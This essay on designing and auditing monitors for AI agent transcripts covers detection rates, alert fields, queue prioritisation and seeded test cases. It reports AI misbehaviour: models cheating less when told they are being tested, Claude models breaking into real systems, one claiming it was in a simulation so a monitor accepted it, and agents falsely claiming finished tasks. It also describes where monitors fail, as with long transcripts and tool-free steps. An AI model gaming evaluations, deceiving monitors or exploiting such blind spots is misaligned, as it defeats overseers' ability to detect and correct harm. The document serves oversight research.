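Synthetic attacks can be easier to catch than real ones, a point GovAI makes about published detection rates. One reason is the length of transcripts. Anthropic's newer monitor caught 87% of a difficult set of test attacks, 63% when 200,000 tokens of harmless material came before the attack, and 32% when another 200,000 also followed it. Anthropic considers the last test less realistic because, in practice, Anthropic runs the monitor many times within one transcript.

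If people have checked a random sample of flags, overestimating the monitor's detection rate barely affects the precision estimate, but it leads reviewers to underestimate how many harmful cases the monitor missed. A monitor that flags 80 harmful transcripts has missed 20 if its detection rate is 80%, but 120 if the rate is actually 40%.

Reviewers may also disagree about which transcripts are harmful. *PreAct-Bench* measured agreement among people who read the early steps of an agent's work and judged whether the agent would go on to act unethically. Their average Krippendorff's alpha was 0.46, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is agreement no better than chance. For cybersecurity it was 0.36, although those readers had a background in the field. Reviewers who can see a whole transcript should agree more often, since they don't have to predict what happens next. But they still have to decide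 whether a reckless deletion counts as harm, or whether an agent that considered sabotage and decided against it needed intervention.

Even rare labelling mistakes can swamp a random audit. Suppose reviewers read 10,000 transcripts, one of which is harmful, and wrongly label one in 1,000 harmless ones as harmful. They will report about 11 harmful cases, eleven times too many. The company could correct for this with the formula

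$$\text{true share} = \frac{\text{reported share} - e}{r - e}$$

where e is the share of harmless transcripts that reviewers wrongly call harmful and r is the share of harmful ones they recognise. But when e is larger than the true share, a small error in e ruins the answer. It is better to have a second and third person read every transcript that someone labels harmful. There will be only about 11 of them, so this costs very little. Checking for harmful transcripts that the first reader dismissed takes more work, because someone has to reread a random sample of the dismissals.

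Reviewers can't resolve some cases, perhaps because an engineer has left the company or the logs are incomplete. If 15 of 200 randomly sampled flags are harmful, 170 are harmless and 15 are unresolved, then between 7.5% and 15% of the sample is harmful. A company that counts unresolved flags as harmless will report only the 7.5%.

Anthropic acknowledges that its investigations may not reliably catch subtle misalignment when the evidence is ambiguous. Its second stage also failed to surface two incidents in which a model accidentally deleted large numbers of computing jobs, probably because that stage focuses on more dangerous behaviour. If nobody had noticed the missing jobs, both flags could have been recorded as false alarms.

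UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, handled a similar problem sensibly when it counted how often models cheated on its tests. It estimated its monitor's miss rate from cheating that people had found by hand, and reported the totals as lower bounds because the monitor might have missed some cases.

Estimates also go out of date. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make AI models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than they had expected. A detection rate measured on last year's model may therefore be too high for this year's. Anthropic also regularly changes its second-stage filters without measuring how many harmful cases the new version misses.

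One response is to give more weight to past cases that resemble current ones. Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *ToolChain-CRC*, do this for agents whose tools and sources change, and they calculate an effective sample size to show how much relevant data remains. If w is the weight of each past case,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum w\right)^2}{\sum w^2}$$

Suppose a company has 1,000 checked flags, but only ten resemble the new model's work, and these ten get half the total weight. The effective sample size is then about 40. If none of the 1,000 was harmful, the rule of three gives an upper limit on the rate of harm of roughly 7.5% instead of 0.3%. A company whose effective sample shrinks this much should collect new cases.

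Finally, models can behave differently when they suspect a test, so a company can't simply take the base rate from its own evaluations. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs on a task, but in only 7% when told that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1 (57% and 53%). The experiment used one task over a couple of days, and peralice calls the results tentative.

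Tests can also overstate how often a model misbehaves. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety tests and in similar real situations at OpenAI, and all six behaved worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured did. A wrong description shifted its behaviour in the opposite direction from a correct one. A base rate taken from tests could therefore be too high or too low, and the company wouldn't know which. Random audits of real traffic avoid most of this problem, which is a good reason to do them even though they find so few cases of harm.

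### A sepsis score in a new hospital

In a well-known example from medicine, a risk score did much worse in a new setting than its developer had reported. Epic Systems, which makes electronic health record software, supplied hundreds of American hospitals with a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) independently tested a sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Patients developed sepsis in about 7% of the stays. The model's AUROC was only 0.63. At the threshold examined, it raised alerts in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. An alert raised the probability of sepsis from about 7% to only 12%.

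Correcting for the base rate would not have solved this, because the low AUROC means the score was worse at distinguishing patients with sepsis from those without it. Part of the gap may come from differences in how Epic and the researchers defined sepsis and its onset, just as reviewers of AI alerts can disagree about what counts as harm.

Epic objected that hospitals are supposed to tune the model before using it. In 2022, the news site STAT reported that the company now advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients' data, and had overhauled the model, which now relied less on whether doctors had ordered antibiotics. That reliance was a problem because a doctor who orders antibiotics may already suspect sepsis. Michigan researchers reported in 2024 that the original model did no better than chance when they counted only scores from before doctors seemed to suspect sepsis.

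An AI monitor's good detection rate could be misleading in the same way. If the known harmful transcripts include an engineer's angry message asking why the agent deleted a branch, the monitor may be detecting the complaint instead of the deletion. It would then miss the cases that nobody had noticed. A company can test for this by cutting off each transcript before the first sign that a person was suspicious.

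The score was useful in one emergency department in Cleveland, where a randomised trial published in 2022 found that patients got antibiotics sooner when doctors and pharmacists saw the model's alerts. Hospitals needed to know how well the score worked on their own patients and in their own routine, and they couldn't learn that from Epic's figures.

### When there is no good estimate

A company may have no sound probability to give for a new monitor or a kind of harm nobody has seen in real traffic. It could still give reviewers a range, a likelihood ratio, the past yield of that type of flag, or a plain statement that the probability is unknown.

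A range shows how uncertain a probability is, and it is sometimes enough to settle the decision. Suppose a flag is worth reading whenever its chance of harm is above 1%, as in the earlier comparison of displays. If the range is 4% to 12%, the flag is worth reading, because both ends are above 1%. A range of 0.8% to 19% leaves the decision open, and reviewers may pick whichever end suits them. The company should also say what the range covers, since one that accounts only for random variation will be too narrow if the synthetic attacks were unrealistic.

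The likelihood ratio leaves out the base rate, which is usually the least certain part of the calculation. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1% and a detection rate between 60% and 95%, the ratio lies between 600 and 950, a much narrower range in relative terms than the range for precision. It also suits a company whose teams have very different base rates, since each team can apply its own. But it is easy to misread, so it is better suited to the people who design the queue than to those who read the flags.

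Where it exists, the past yield, such as "15 of 200 randomly checked flags of this type were harmful", is the strongest source because it reflects how the monitor performs on real traffic, without any assumption about synthetic attacks. But rare types have short histories. If none of 12 past flags of one type was harmful, the true rate could still be as high as 22%. The company can supplement a short history with data from the rest of the queue, where the overall rate is 7.4%. It can add 20 hypothetical flags of this type and count 7.4% of them, or about 1.5, as harmful. The estimate is then (0 + 1.5)/(12 + 20), or about 5%. The choice of 20 is a judgement about how similar the types are, and the company should check it against later results.

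"Not known" is the right answer when a range would cover nearly everything or when the type of flag is completely new. Gao applied this principle in a test that had only 23 independent harmless cases. Even capping false alarms at 10% with 95% confidence requires 29 such cases, so the monitor set no threshold and raised no alarms. Gao did not count having no false alarms as a success.

However, a busy reviewer may treat "not known" as "probably nothing". To prevent this, the company could send such flags to a person by default until it has results for a few dozen of them, which would also supply the missing estimate. If 30 random flags were checked and none were harmful, the upper limit on the share that are harmful would be about 10%.

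## What should an alert and a queue show?

A reviewer who receives an alert must first decide whether to read the transcript. Reading is worthwhile if the probability of harm, multiplied by the loss that reading would prevent, outweighs the effort of reading.

### When is a flag worth reading?

If p is the probability that the transcript is harmful, L the loss averted if it is, and c the cost of reading it, the rule is

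$$p \times L > c \quad\Leftrightarrow\quad p > \frac{c}{L}$$

Suppose reading a transcript takes half an hour and costs $50, and catching a harmful case averts a loss of $1,000,000. A flag is then worth reading if its chance of being harmful is above a threshold of 1 in 20,000. A typical flag in the running example has a 7.4% chance, nearly 1,500 times the threshold, so it is worth reading even though it is probably a false alarm. It would be worth reading as long as the loss averted were more than about $675.

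The same rule shows when reading a transcript isn't worth the cost. About 20 of the 998,920 unflagged transcripts in the example are harmful, so reading a random one costs $50 and averts $20 of harm on average. In Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts, about 1 in 1.3 million of those that passed the first scan was harmful. Paying a person $50 to read one of these is worthwhile only if catching an incident averts more than $65 million of harm. If a model can read one for ten cents, the threshold falls to $130,000.

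The loss averted is usually much smaller than the damage an agent could do, because the reviewer may miss the harm or find it too late. If reviewers recognise 70% of harmful cases, and catching one prevents a fifth of the damage, then reviewing a harmful case averts $1 million on average only if the potential damage is about $7 million. Reading can also cost far more than $50, because some runs are too long to read in half an hour. According to Anthropic, the runs in which Claude models broke into real systems each involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

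Staff who would rather not put a dollar value on sabotage can instead ask how many harmless transcripts they would be willing to read to catch one harmful one. An answer of 20,000 gives almost the same threshold as the dollar figures above.

### Which flags should come first?

The threshold rule assumes that reviewers have time for every flag that passes it. Anthropic's reviewers, who read about 50 of 100,000 flags a week, clearly don't. For them, the main cost of reading one flag is not reading another, so they should start with the flags that avert the most expected loss per minute:

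$$\text{priority} = \frac{p \times L}{\text{minutes needed to read}}$$

Suppose one flag has an 87% chance of being a wrongly deleted branch. Catching the mistake would save $500 and checking takes five minutes, so checking this flag saves an expected $87 per minute. Another flag has only a 0.7% chance of being a hidden backdoor, but catching one would save $1,000,000. Even if checking takes an hour, it saves an expected $117 or so per minute, so the reviewer should check this flag first.

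L is the weak point because it is often little more than a guess. If someone assigns a loss of $10 billion to a far-fetched kind of sabotage, flags for it will fill the top of the queue however unlikely they are to be real. Using a few severity levels, each ten times worse than the last, makes such guesses easier to check. The company can also reserve some reading time for each kind of harm and some for randomly chosen flags, which supply the frequencies for future alerts.

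The threshold is still useful for deciding how many reviewers to hire. If reading the best flag left unread each week would avert $500 of harm on average and cost $50, the company has too few reviewers.

### Net benefit

Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin introduced a related method for medical tests in 2006, called decision curve analysis. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* explains that it compares a test with treating every patient and with treating none. The comparison starts from a threshold probability, the lowest chance of disease at which treatment or further testing is justified. With $p_t$ for this threshold, the net benefit of reading every flag is

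$$\text{detection rate} \times \text{base rate} - \text{false-alarm rate} \times (1 - \text{base rate}) \times \frac{p_t}{1 - p_t}$$

The first term counts the harmful cases caught. The second subtracts the false alarms, weighted by the odds to put them on the same scale as the caught cases. If a 1% chance of harm is just enough to justify reading, then 99 wasted readings offset one caught case, so each false alarm subtracts 1/99 of a case.

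The next table gives the net benefit, measured in harmful cases, for the million transcripts in the running example. Reading nothing always has a net benefit of zero. The last column assumes that alerts show the calibrated probabilities from the earlier comparison of displays (0.7%, 5% or 87%) and reviewers read only the flags above the threshold.

| Threshold | Read every transcript | Read every flag | Read only flags above the threshold |
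|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20,000 | 50 | 80 | 80 |
| 1% | −10,000 | 70 | 73 |
| 10% | −111,000 | −31 | 68 |

Showing the probability doesn't change what people read at a threshold of 1 in 20,000, because every flag is worth reading. At a threshold of 10%, reading every flag is worse than reading none, but showing the probability makes the monitor useful again. A company should therefore work out its thresholds before putting much effort into estimating exact probabilities.

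Net benefit also helps when other measures disagree. *Decision curve analysis* describes two models that predict whether a biopsy will find prostate cancer. One ranked patients better, with an AUROC of 0.67 against 0.61, but its probabilities were somewhat miscalibrated. A doctor can't tell from those facts alone which model to use, but can by comparing the models' net benefit.

Decision curves plot net benefit over a range of reasonable thresholds, which is useful when people disagree about how bad a missed incident is compared with a false alarm. A company should draw one for each kind of harm, because deleted branches and sabotaged safety tests justify very different amounts of reading.

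### A filled-in alert

The alert below is for the transcript with the access token. The details are invented.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Possible harm | The agent copied an engineer's access token to a shared computing cluster. |
| How often such flags are harmful | Of 240 randomly chosen flags for moved credentials, 12 were harmful (5%, probably between 3% and 9%). |
| Date of the figures | Staff read these flags between September and November 2026. The monitor has not changed since. |
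| Severity if harmful | Moderate. Other users of the cluster could change the company's code. |
| Time left to act | The agent is still running. The token works until someone revokes it, which takes a minute. |
| Passages that triggered the flag | At step 212 the agent read the token. At step 215 it copied the token to the cluster. |
| What the monitor could not see | The engineer's instructions, and 40 earlier steps that were not sampled. |
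| Provenance | Infrastructure team. The register lists no security test for this project. |
| Related flags | One more from the same run, not yet read. |
| Suggested next step | Revoke the token, then ask the engineer whether the upload was intended. |

The alert gives the frequency in counts, already calculated, because people in the medical experiments understood that form best. It names the reference class because 5% applies only to flags for moved credentials. Naming the class also helps reviewers avoid counting the same evidence twice, a mistake the radiologists made with the AI's readings of chest X-rays. All 240 earlier flags involved a credential, so finding the token in the transcript is no reason to go above 5%, but learning that outsiders can log in to the cluster is a reason to do so.

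The alert uses all 240 flags because the infrastructure team's own record is too short. The range shows how much the count could be off by chance, and the date lets reviewers check whether the monitor or the agents have changed since then.

Severity has its own field because a single "risk" grade could mean either a likely but minor problem or an unlikely but serious one. Severity also affects the response. An engineer can simply restore a deleted branch, but a possible backdoor may need a specialist, and there may be reason not to alert the agent in the meantime.

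The time a reviewer has left depends partly on what the monitor has already done. Anthropic's classifier for its test environments ends the task before it alerts anyone, so its alerts can usually wait longer than alerts about an agent that is still running. The time left also depends on how long the evidence is kept. According to rud.is, Anthropic is moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days. Unless the company keeps flagged transcripts longer, a reviewer who opens an alert after five weeks may find that the transcript has been deleted.

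A suggested next step is useful because each action requires a different probability of harm to justify it. Suppose acting in time would prevent a $20,000 loss. Revoking the token costs perhaps $20 of someone's time, so a 0.1% chance of harm is enough to justify it. Suspending the engineer's account might cost $5,000 in lost work, so it requires a 25% chance. A 5% chance therefore justifies revoking the token at once but not suspending the account.

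The passages should show commands and their results separately from the agent's own account of them. In one of the break-ins, Claude Mythos 5 kept writing that it was in a simulation, and a monitor that read this reasoning accepted the claim. Anthropic then showed other copies of the model each result from that run without the preceding context. These copies were much more likely than the original to recognise that the system was real. Human reviewers might also benefit from seeing the results before the agent's explanation.

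Sometimes software can check the agent's claim directly, which is more useful than giving the reviewer a probability. For example, if a customer-service agent wrote that it had issued a refund, the alert can show whether the payment database has a record of it.

Reviewers also need to know what the monitor didn't check, or they may assume that the rest of a transcript is safe because nothing else was flagged. One of Anthropic's two main monitors reads only what the model writes, not the prompt, so it can't tell whether the user asked for a suspicious action. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) also criticises the company for not monitoring steps in which the agent uses no tools. An agent can't delete a file in such a step, but it could plan or persuade the user of something.

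Reviewers should also have to give a reason when they dismiss an alert. They might decide that the monitor misread the transcript, that the event happened but someone had authorised it, that it happened but did no harm, or that they could not tell. These reasons require different responses, but a single "false positive" button records them all the same way. After finding that reviewers had wrongly dismissed flags on flawed training tasks, Anthropic began tightening its criteria for dismissals. Requiring a reason would make such criteria easier to enforce.

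### What provenance adds

Provenance means who produced a transcript and for what purpose. Anthropic's 2026 review of its contractors' conversations shows how much less reviewers may have to read when they have this information. From May 2025 to April 2026, the company's bioweapon filters did not run on conversations between its models and the outside contractors who rate and test them. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. The software kept no record of what the filters would have flagged, so Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message the contractors sent.

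Of the 1,197 transcripts that the model graded as high risk, all but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from red-teaming. Filtering by source therefore reduced the number of transcripts to read by 95%, and staff read the remaining 62 in full. They found no clearly concerning misuse, although The Next Web reports that a handful of the conversations they read could have served either legitimate or harmful purposes.

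It had not shown that the other 1,135 transcripts were harmless. Anthropic acknowledges that before April 2026 a threat actor could probably have got a job with one of its vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough. Someone seeking help with a weapon would have had good reason to apply for that role, so it was sensible for the staff to check 30 red-teaming transcripts at random. Checking a random sample of the 757 transcripts from Anthropic's own teams would test the assumption that employees are safe.

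The gap arose because the contractors' traffic carried a label intended for internal use, which switched off both the filters and the logging. A company should therefore use provenance to sort flags, but never to stop recording them. It should take provenance from a register of approved tests, not from the transcript, because a malicious user can claim to be a red-teamer and an agent can wrongly conclude that it is in a simulation.

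### The queue as a whole

The company estimates how many harmful flags will remain in the queue after the reviewers finish for the week by adding up the unread flags' probabilities of being harmful. Individual alerts don't show this total. The example below divides the running example's 1,080 flags into four invented types and, for simplicity, assumes that flags of the same type are equally likely to be harmful.

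| Type of flag | Flags | Expected harmful cases | Minutes to read one | Loss averted per harmful case | Expected loss averted per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed a safety test | 20 | 1 | 60 | $1,000,000 | $833 |
| Moved a credential | 300 | 15 | 10 | $20,000 | $100 |
| Deleted files | 520 | 52 | 5 | $2,000 | $40 |
| Scanned a network | 240 | 12 | 15 | $10,000 | $33 |

Reviewers with 40 hours could read all the flags about safety tests and 120 of those about credentials. They would find about seven harmful cases and avert an expected loss of $1,120,000. If they spent the 40 hours on flags about deleted files, they would find 48 harmful cases but avert an expected loss of only $96,000. A manager who judged reviewers by the number of harmful cases they found would wrongly reward them for choosing the deleted files.

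The queue view should also show that the 940 unread flags probably contain 73 harmful cases, worth about $404,000. Reading all 940 flags would take another 133 hours and cost about $13,000 at $100 an hour, so this company should hire more reviewers. Another 20 harmful cases never reached the queue because the monitor didn't flag them.

These totals depend on calibrated probabilities, and even then they are uncertain. A queue with 80 expected harmful cases could easily contain from 63 to 97, and the range is wider if many flags share a cause, such as one faulty instruction given to a hundred agents. The queue should group such flags into a single case so that a reviewer can settle them together. For misuse, it should group flags by account. According to Rud.is, Anthropic has caught several attacks made through stolen accounts or keys only by looking across many requests.

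### How much does more reading find?

A manager deciding how much review to pay for needs to know the recall at each budget, which is the share of all harmful cases that would be among the transcripts reviewers have time to read. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) calculated this for false success, where an agent wrongly claims to have finished a task. For example, an airline's agent might tell a customer that a refund is on its way when the database has no record of one.

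Advani used 9,876 simulated customer-service runs in which the final state of the database showed whether each task was complete. A simple classifier based on words and word pairs ranked the runs by how likely they were to be false successes. The table converts the published rates into counts per 1,000 runs, of which about 69 were false successes. The last column shows the precision of only the flags added at each step.

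| Share of runs flagged | False successes found | False alarms | Recall | Precision | Precision of the added flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 36 | 14 | 51% | 72% | 72% |
| 10% | 50 | 50 | 72% | 50% | 28% |
| 20% | 62 | 138 | 89% | 31% | 12% |

At a 10% flag rate, the classifier found 72% of the false successes, and half of its flags were right. At 20%, its overall precision was 31%, but only about one in eight of the additional flags was right. The queue view should show how many of the additional flags are likely to be right as well as the overall precision, because a manager who sees only the overall figure might expect about three in ten of the extra readings to find something.

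The maximum recall at a given flag rate also depends on how common the harm is. Advani reports that the best language-model judge found only 13% of false successes at the same 10% flag rate, but comparing this with the classifier's recall is unfair to the judge. The judge's published recall and precision are consistent with a smaller test set in which nearly half the runs were false successes. Even a perfect judge could find only about a fifth of the false successes by flagging 10% of such a set. The judge was still worse than the classifier at ranking runs, with an AUROC of 0.64 against about 0.83.

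Even the classifier would probably perform worse in use than in the test. The test excluded the roughly 11% of runs in which the agent admitted failure or ended with an ambiguous message. The classifier also ranked runs much less accurately when Advani trained it on airline tasks and tested it on retail tasks, or the reverse, and its AUROC was then at most about 0.7. Advani recommends using it to choose runs for people to check, not as a monitor that acts alone.

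The queue view should calculate recall from everything the monitor was supposed to catch, not just the alerts that remain after filtering. Thezvi reports that Anthropic's second stage reduces false alarms by a factor of about 185 but in two cases lost most of the true positives. If a filter like that kept 40 of the 80 harmful flags in the running example and only about 5 of the 1,000 false alarms, precision would rise from 7.4% to 88%. The queue would look better to reviewers, even though recall had fallen from 80% to 40%.

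### Who needs which number?

Much of the confusion over alerts comes from showing reviewers statistics that engineers collected for another purpose.

| Role | Decisions | Statistics |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Whether to read, ask, stop the agent or escalate | Past frequency with its range, severity, time left, provenance, what the monitor could not see |
| Monitor designer | Where to set the threshold and when to recalibrate | p-values, size of the calibration set, false-alarm rate, detection rate for each kind of harm, likelihood ratios |
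| Manager | How many reviewers to hire and which traffic to monitor | Coverage, expected harmful cases unread, recall at the current budget, time from flag to action |

The p-value is for the monitor's designers, who can use it to limit false alarms and detect drift. It shouldn't appear on the front of an alert, because reviewers will probably misread it and the past frequency already reflects the monitor's threshold. A details page can give the p-value and the size of the calibration set for anyone investigating the monitor.

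For a new kind of flag with no history, the p-value may be the only statistic available. Even then, "Probability of harm unknown: send to a person" is a better first line for the alert than "p = 0.001".

Managers need coverage figures because an absence of flags means little where the monitor seldom runs. According to rud.is, the security incidents that led Anthropic to raise its risk rating all happened in traffic where only 0.2% of exchanges are checked. Such figures suit a document like Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, which has an appendix on internal monitoring, but they would clutter an individual alert.

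Managers also decide what happens to a flag that nobody reads. In spring 2026, Anthropic was producing training tasks faster than its staff could vet them, and some flawed ones stayed in use. The company then froze changes for about a month, flagged more than 10% of the tasks and, by its own account, reinstated those only after fixing them. Under that rule, a backlog delays training but doesn't let flawed tasks through. A company can't pause every flagged agent, but it could do so for the few types of flag where a mistake would be hard to undo.

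### Rankings, tiers and hidden numbers

A company could instead sort the queue and show no probabilities. This is enough for reviewers who always read the same number of flags, but a ranking looks the same in a quiet week as in a dangerous one. The flag at the top might have an 87% chance of being harmful one week and 0.6% the next.

Coarse tiers are a good compromise. With three tiers, the company has to estimate only three frequencies, and a few hundred checked flags in each tier give much better estimates than the same number spread over a hundred different percentages. A tier labeled "5%, based on 240 checked flags" is also more trustworthy than "6.3%" from a model that nobody has checked at that level of detail. Reviewers may ignore the lowest tier, as students did with yellow warnings in the chemical-plant experiments, so each tier should come with an instruction, such as "read today",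 "read this week" or "read a random tenth". Severity still needs its own field, or a 0.7% chance of a backdoor will end up in the same tier as a 0.7% chance of a deleted branch.

The third option is to hide the number until the reviewer has made a first judgement. This protects against anchoring, but reviewers can't use a hidden number to choose which flags to open, so the queue has to be sorted for them. The highlighted passages can also anchor reviewers, but hiding those would make a 34-hour run almost impossible to review. The experiments also have mixed results on whether people rely on an AI's number too much or too little, so there is no strong case for hiding it everywhere.

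For most queues, the best starting point is probably to sort alerts by expected loss averted per minute of review and print each tier's frequency on the alert. Hiding the frequency at first makes most sense when a case could end in a serious accusation, because an independent opinion is then worth the extra time. If the reviewer judges a transcript harmless but the hidden frequency is 87%, a second person should read the transcript before anyone closes the case.

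## How can one check that reviewers catch what matters?

Wrongly dismissing a harmful transcript leaves the same record as correctly dismissing a harmless one, so a company can't tell from its ordinary records what share of harmful cases its reviewers catch. It can find out by adding transcripts it already knows to be harmful or harmless, called seeded cases, to the queue and counting how many of each the reviewers escalate.

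### Fake guns and blind samples

Airports have tested their staff this way for years. The US Transportation Security Administration uses software that adds pictures of guns or explosives to X-ray images of real passengers' bags. According to *Aviation Security*, a 2016 report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office, managers must check each screener's results every month. Anyone who spots less than a target percentage of the fake items must take remedial training.

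TSA made poor use of the results. GAO found that the national data were incomplete in every year from 2009 to 2014, partly because some airports' machines couldn't upload results automatically. TSA also didn't analyse the data nationally until 2017, when it concluded that the fake images kept screeners alert but were little help in designing training, because the software inserted them at random. A company could avoid this problem by planting a set number of cases for each kind of harm. It could then see, for example, that reviewers catch stolen credentials but miss weakened safety tests.

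TSA also runs covert tests, in which people try to carry prohibited items through a checkpoint. In 2015 it decided that earlier results from one of its testing programmes were unreliable and probably made screeners look better than they were. GAO later found that at some local tests the coordinator stood at the checkpoint, which may have warned screeners that a test was under way. According to GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019), a new process for fixing the weaknesses found in covert tests hadn't fully worked.

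Clinical laboratories in the United States must similarly process samples with known but undisclosed results alongside real patients' samples, or face sanctions (Pistillo and colleagues). The laboratories don't know the right answers, but they may know which samples are tests.

An AI company can test its reviewers by placing a seeded case in the review queue. If it places the case in the agents' traffic instead, it also tests the monitor and filters. Airport security has the same choice between showing a fake gun on the X-ray screen, which tests one screener, and putting a real gun in a suitcase, which tests the whole checkpoint.

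### Ability and willingness to escalate

A reviewer who escalates everything will catch every harmful case, so a catch rate means little by itself. The company also needs to know how many harmless cases the reviewer escalates. Suppose two reviewers each read 100 harmful and 100 harmless seeded cases.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful cases escalated | 70% | 90% |
| Harmless cases escalated | 10% | 30% |
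| Ability to tell them apart (d′) | 1.81 | 1.81 |
| Reluctance to escalate (c) | 0.38 | −0.38 |

B is only more willing to escalate, which makes B look like the better reviewer. The last two rows come from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to separate ability from willingness. It assumes that every transcript seems suspicious to the reviewer to some degree. The degree of suspicion follows a bell curve for harmless transcripts and another of the same width, centred higher, for harmful ones. The reviewer escalates any transcript that seems more suspicious than a personal cut-off.

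The distance between the centres of the curves, in standard deviations, is d′. The position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between them is c, which is positive for a reluctant reviewer. If H is the share of harmful cases escalated and F the share of harmless ones,

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

Here z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(70%) is 0.52 and z(90%) is 1.28. d′ is 0.52 − (−1.28) for A and 1.28 − (−0.52) for B, or about 1.8 for both.

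Training might help both reviewers, but telling A to be more like B would only move A's cut-off. Whether that is worth doing depends on how bad a missed harmful case is compared with a needless escalation. With the running example's 1,080 flags, of which 80 are harmful, A would catch 56 harmful cases and escalate 100 harmless ones. B would catch 72 and escalate 300. B therefore makes 200 more needless escalations than A to catch 16 more harmful cases, or 12.5 for each extra catch.

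The formulas fail if a reviewer catches everything, because z(100%) is infinite. A common correction replaces 100% with 1 − 1/(2N), where N is the number of cases, so a reviewer who catches 20 out of 20 gets 97.5%. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) also uses this correction. Even with it, d′ is very uncertain in samples this small. If A and B had read only 20 cases of each kind, a measured d′ of 1.8 could mean a true value anywhere from about 0.9 to 2.8.

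### How many seeded cases?

Suppose a company wants reviewers to catch 90% of harmful cases and considers 70% unacceptable. It could give a reviewer 30 harmful seeded cases and require them to catch at least 26. A reviewer with a true catch rate of 90% would pass 82% of the time, and one with a true rate of 70% would pass 3% of the time.

Comparing two reviewers takes more cases, because chance affects both results. The company needs about 62 harmful cases per reviewer to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between catch rates of 70% and 90%, with a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none. Telling 80% from 90% takes about 200 per reviewer.

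These numbers are large compared with how much companies read now. If five of the 50 or so transcripts that Anthropic's staff read each week were harmful seeded cases, it would take six weeks to reach 30. Thirty cases would be enough to test the team as a whole, but not each person in it. The cases also have to differ, because thirty versions of the same credential theft would mostly test whether reviewers can recognise that one theft.

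### Do planted cases make reviewers better?

Seeded cases might reduce misses as well as measure them. In 2007 Wolfe and colleagues reported several attempts to weaken the low-prevalence effect, the tendency to miss rare targets. The review *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* reports that most failed, but that a burst of practice with common targets and feedback after each answer seemed to help. People then missed fewer targets in a session where targets were rare and they got no feedback.

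Newly trained airport screeners later showed a similar benefit. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* reports that the screeners searched five sets of bags, of which only the fourth contained many weapons. They did better on the fourth set, and the improvement carried over to the fifth, though some of the improvement may have come from practice.

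The burst can also be spread over a session. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked 102 students to look for a letter T among Ls. A T appeared in 10% of the 250 ordinary trials. Adding 50 trials with feedback helped students find more of the Ts in the ordinary trials, and it worked about equally well whether the extra trials came in one block or were scattered through the session. Scattered cases suit a review queue better because they also show when a reviewer's performance starts to slip.

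The benefit was narrow. In another experiment, 160 students looked for either a T or an O. If every planted target was a T, students got better at finding Ts but not Os. They did get slightly better at finding a target that made up a fifth of the planted ones. Eye tracking suggested a reason. Students with planted targets looked first at items resembling the target planted most often, but they didn't inspect more of the display. A reviewer who keeps finding planted credential thefts may likewise learn to look for credentials without paying more attention to anything else. A company should therefore include every kind of harm it cares about among its seeded cases.

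Reviewers who catch more targets may have become better at recognizing them, or only more willing to report them. Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that when targets became rarer, people became much more reluctant to report one, by about 1.8 standard deviations. Smaller studies tended to find larger shifts, so this may be an overestimate. People's ability to tell targets from other items did not reliably change. Becker and colleagues think their planted trials did improve ability, because false alarms didn't increase. But false alarms were so rare, at around 1% to 2%, that a small increase would have been easy to miss.

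Feedback on ordinary cases could make reviewers less likely to report rare problems. Caruso and colleagues found that people became even more reluctant to report rare targets if they learned after every trial whether they had been right. Most of that feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. Reviewers still need to learn how their cases turned out, so a monthly summary may be safer than a message after each dismissal. The evidence is thin, because only one publication in the analysis tested summaries.

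Some researchers have misled people about their own performance. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* found that this helps, and in an earlier experiment people missed fewer targets after being falsely told that they had missed some. A company shouldn't copy this, because reviewers who discovered the deception would have little reason to trust the frequencies printed on their alerts.

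### Keeping the planted cases separate

Seeded cases distort a company's other statistics unless someone removes them. Suppose the company adds 40 harmful seeded cases to the running example's 1,080 flags. If it leaves them in, 120 of 1,120 flags will appear to be harmful, and measured precision will rise from 7.4% to 10.7%. If it also counts them as real traffic, the base rate will appear to be 0.014% instead of 0.01%. If they end up in the calibration set for p-values, the monitor will miss more real cases, as it does when that set contains undetected harmful transcripts.

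The company should keep the list of seeded cases outside the review software and exclude these cases before calculating any statistics about real traffic. It should also tell reviewers that the queue contains seeded cases, without saying which ones. Otherwise reviewers will find harm more often than the alerts lead them to expect. As soon as a reviewer decides on a seeded case, the software should tell them it was seeded, before anyone questions a real engineer or stops a real agent.

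Reviewers who recognise seeded cases will make the catch rate look too high. If they recognise a share r of the harmful ones and escalate all of those, while catching a share h of the rest, the measured rate is

$$r + (1 - r)\,h$$

After a few months, reviewers may recognise planted cases from small details, much as the word-counting detector described earlier recognised attacks in a benchmark. A team that catches only 60% of real cases but recognises 40% of the planted ones will appear to catch 76%, because it catches the 40% it recognises plus 60% of the rest.

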